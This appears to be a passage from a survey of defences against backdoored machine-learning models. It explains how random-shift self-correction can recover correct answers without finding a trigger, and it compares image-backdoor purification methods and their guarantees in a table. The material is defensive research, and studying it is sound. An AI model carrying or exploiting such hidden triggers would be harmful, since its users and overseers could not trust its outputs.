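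### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

None of the methods described so far comes with a proof that it removes triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves removal for some tasks, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The proof relies on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change, rather than on any property of the suspect model.

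A simple example shows the principle. Suppose the correct answer for a number x is 3x. The suspect model is right on 99 per cent of ordinary inputs, but the attacker controls its answers on the rest, including the answer for x = 4. Instead of asking about 4, the defender picks a random number r, asks for the answers to 4 + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. If both answers are correct, the result is

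3(4 + r) − 3r = 12,

whatever r is.

If 4 + r and r both follow the distribution of ordinary inputs, the model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer on each. The difference between the two answers is then correct at least 98 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with 15 independent values of r and taking the median reduces the chance of a wrong result to below one in a billion. The attacker cannot prevent this with a cleverer trigger, because the defender never runs the model on the triggered input itself.

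Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that backdoors can be mitigated in two ways. *Local mitigation* corrects the model's output for one input at a time, and applies when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. *Global mitigation* removes all backdoors from the model at once, and requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is made up of a limited number of strong wave-like components. Both need only the model's outputs, and local mitigation takes less computation.

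These methods also change the input, but unlike the others, they use a random shift that is not learned and that the suspect model does not influence. The defender then combines the answers to several inputs instead of looking for one safe version of the picture.

The guarantee does not carry over to ordinary image classification. Adding two photographs does not produce a photograph whose label is the sum of their labels, and nobody has shown that the rule separating cats from dogs is close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixels. A defender relying on the guarantee must first know that the task has a suitable structure.

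The table sets out the requirements of each method. "None" in the last column means that no proof of trigger removal supports the method.

| Method | Data or outside help | Access to the suspect model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE | Thousands of unlabelled benign pictures similar to the training data | Gradients, or probabilities with a surrogate | None |
| RVPT | A few labelled clean pictures per class | Internal layers, in training and use | None |
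| BDMAE | A trusted masked autoencoder | Predicted labels | None |
| ZIP | A trusted diffusion model | None for restoration | None |
| SemPurify | A trusted tagging model and image generator | None for restoration | None |
| TRIM | Trusted segmentation and filling methods | Predicted labels | None |
| BProm | Labelled pictures for a second task | Outputs | None; detects backdoors without removing them |
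| Local mitigation | Knowledge that the true answers are nearly linear or polynomial | Outputs | Correct answer with high probability for each input |
| Global mitigation | Knowledge that the true labels are nearly Fourier-heavy | Outputs | Removal of all backdoors under that assumption |
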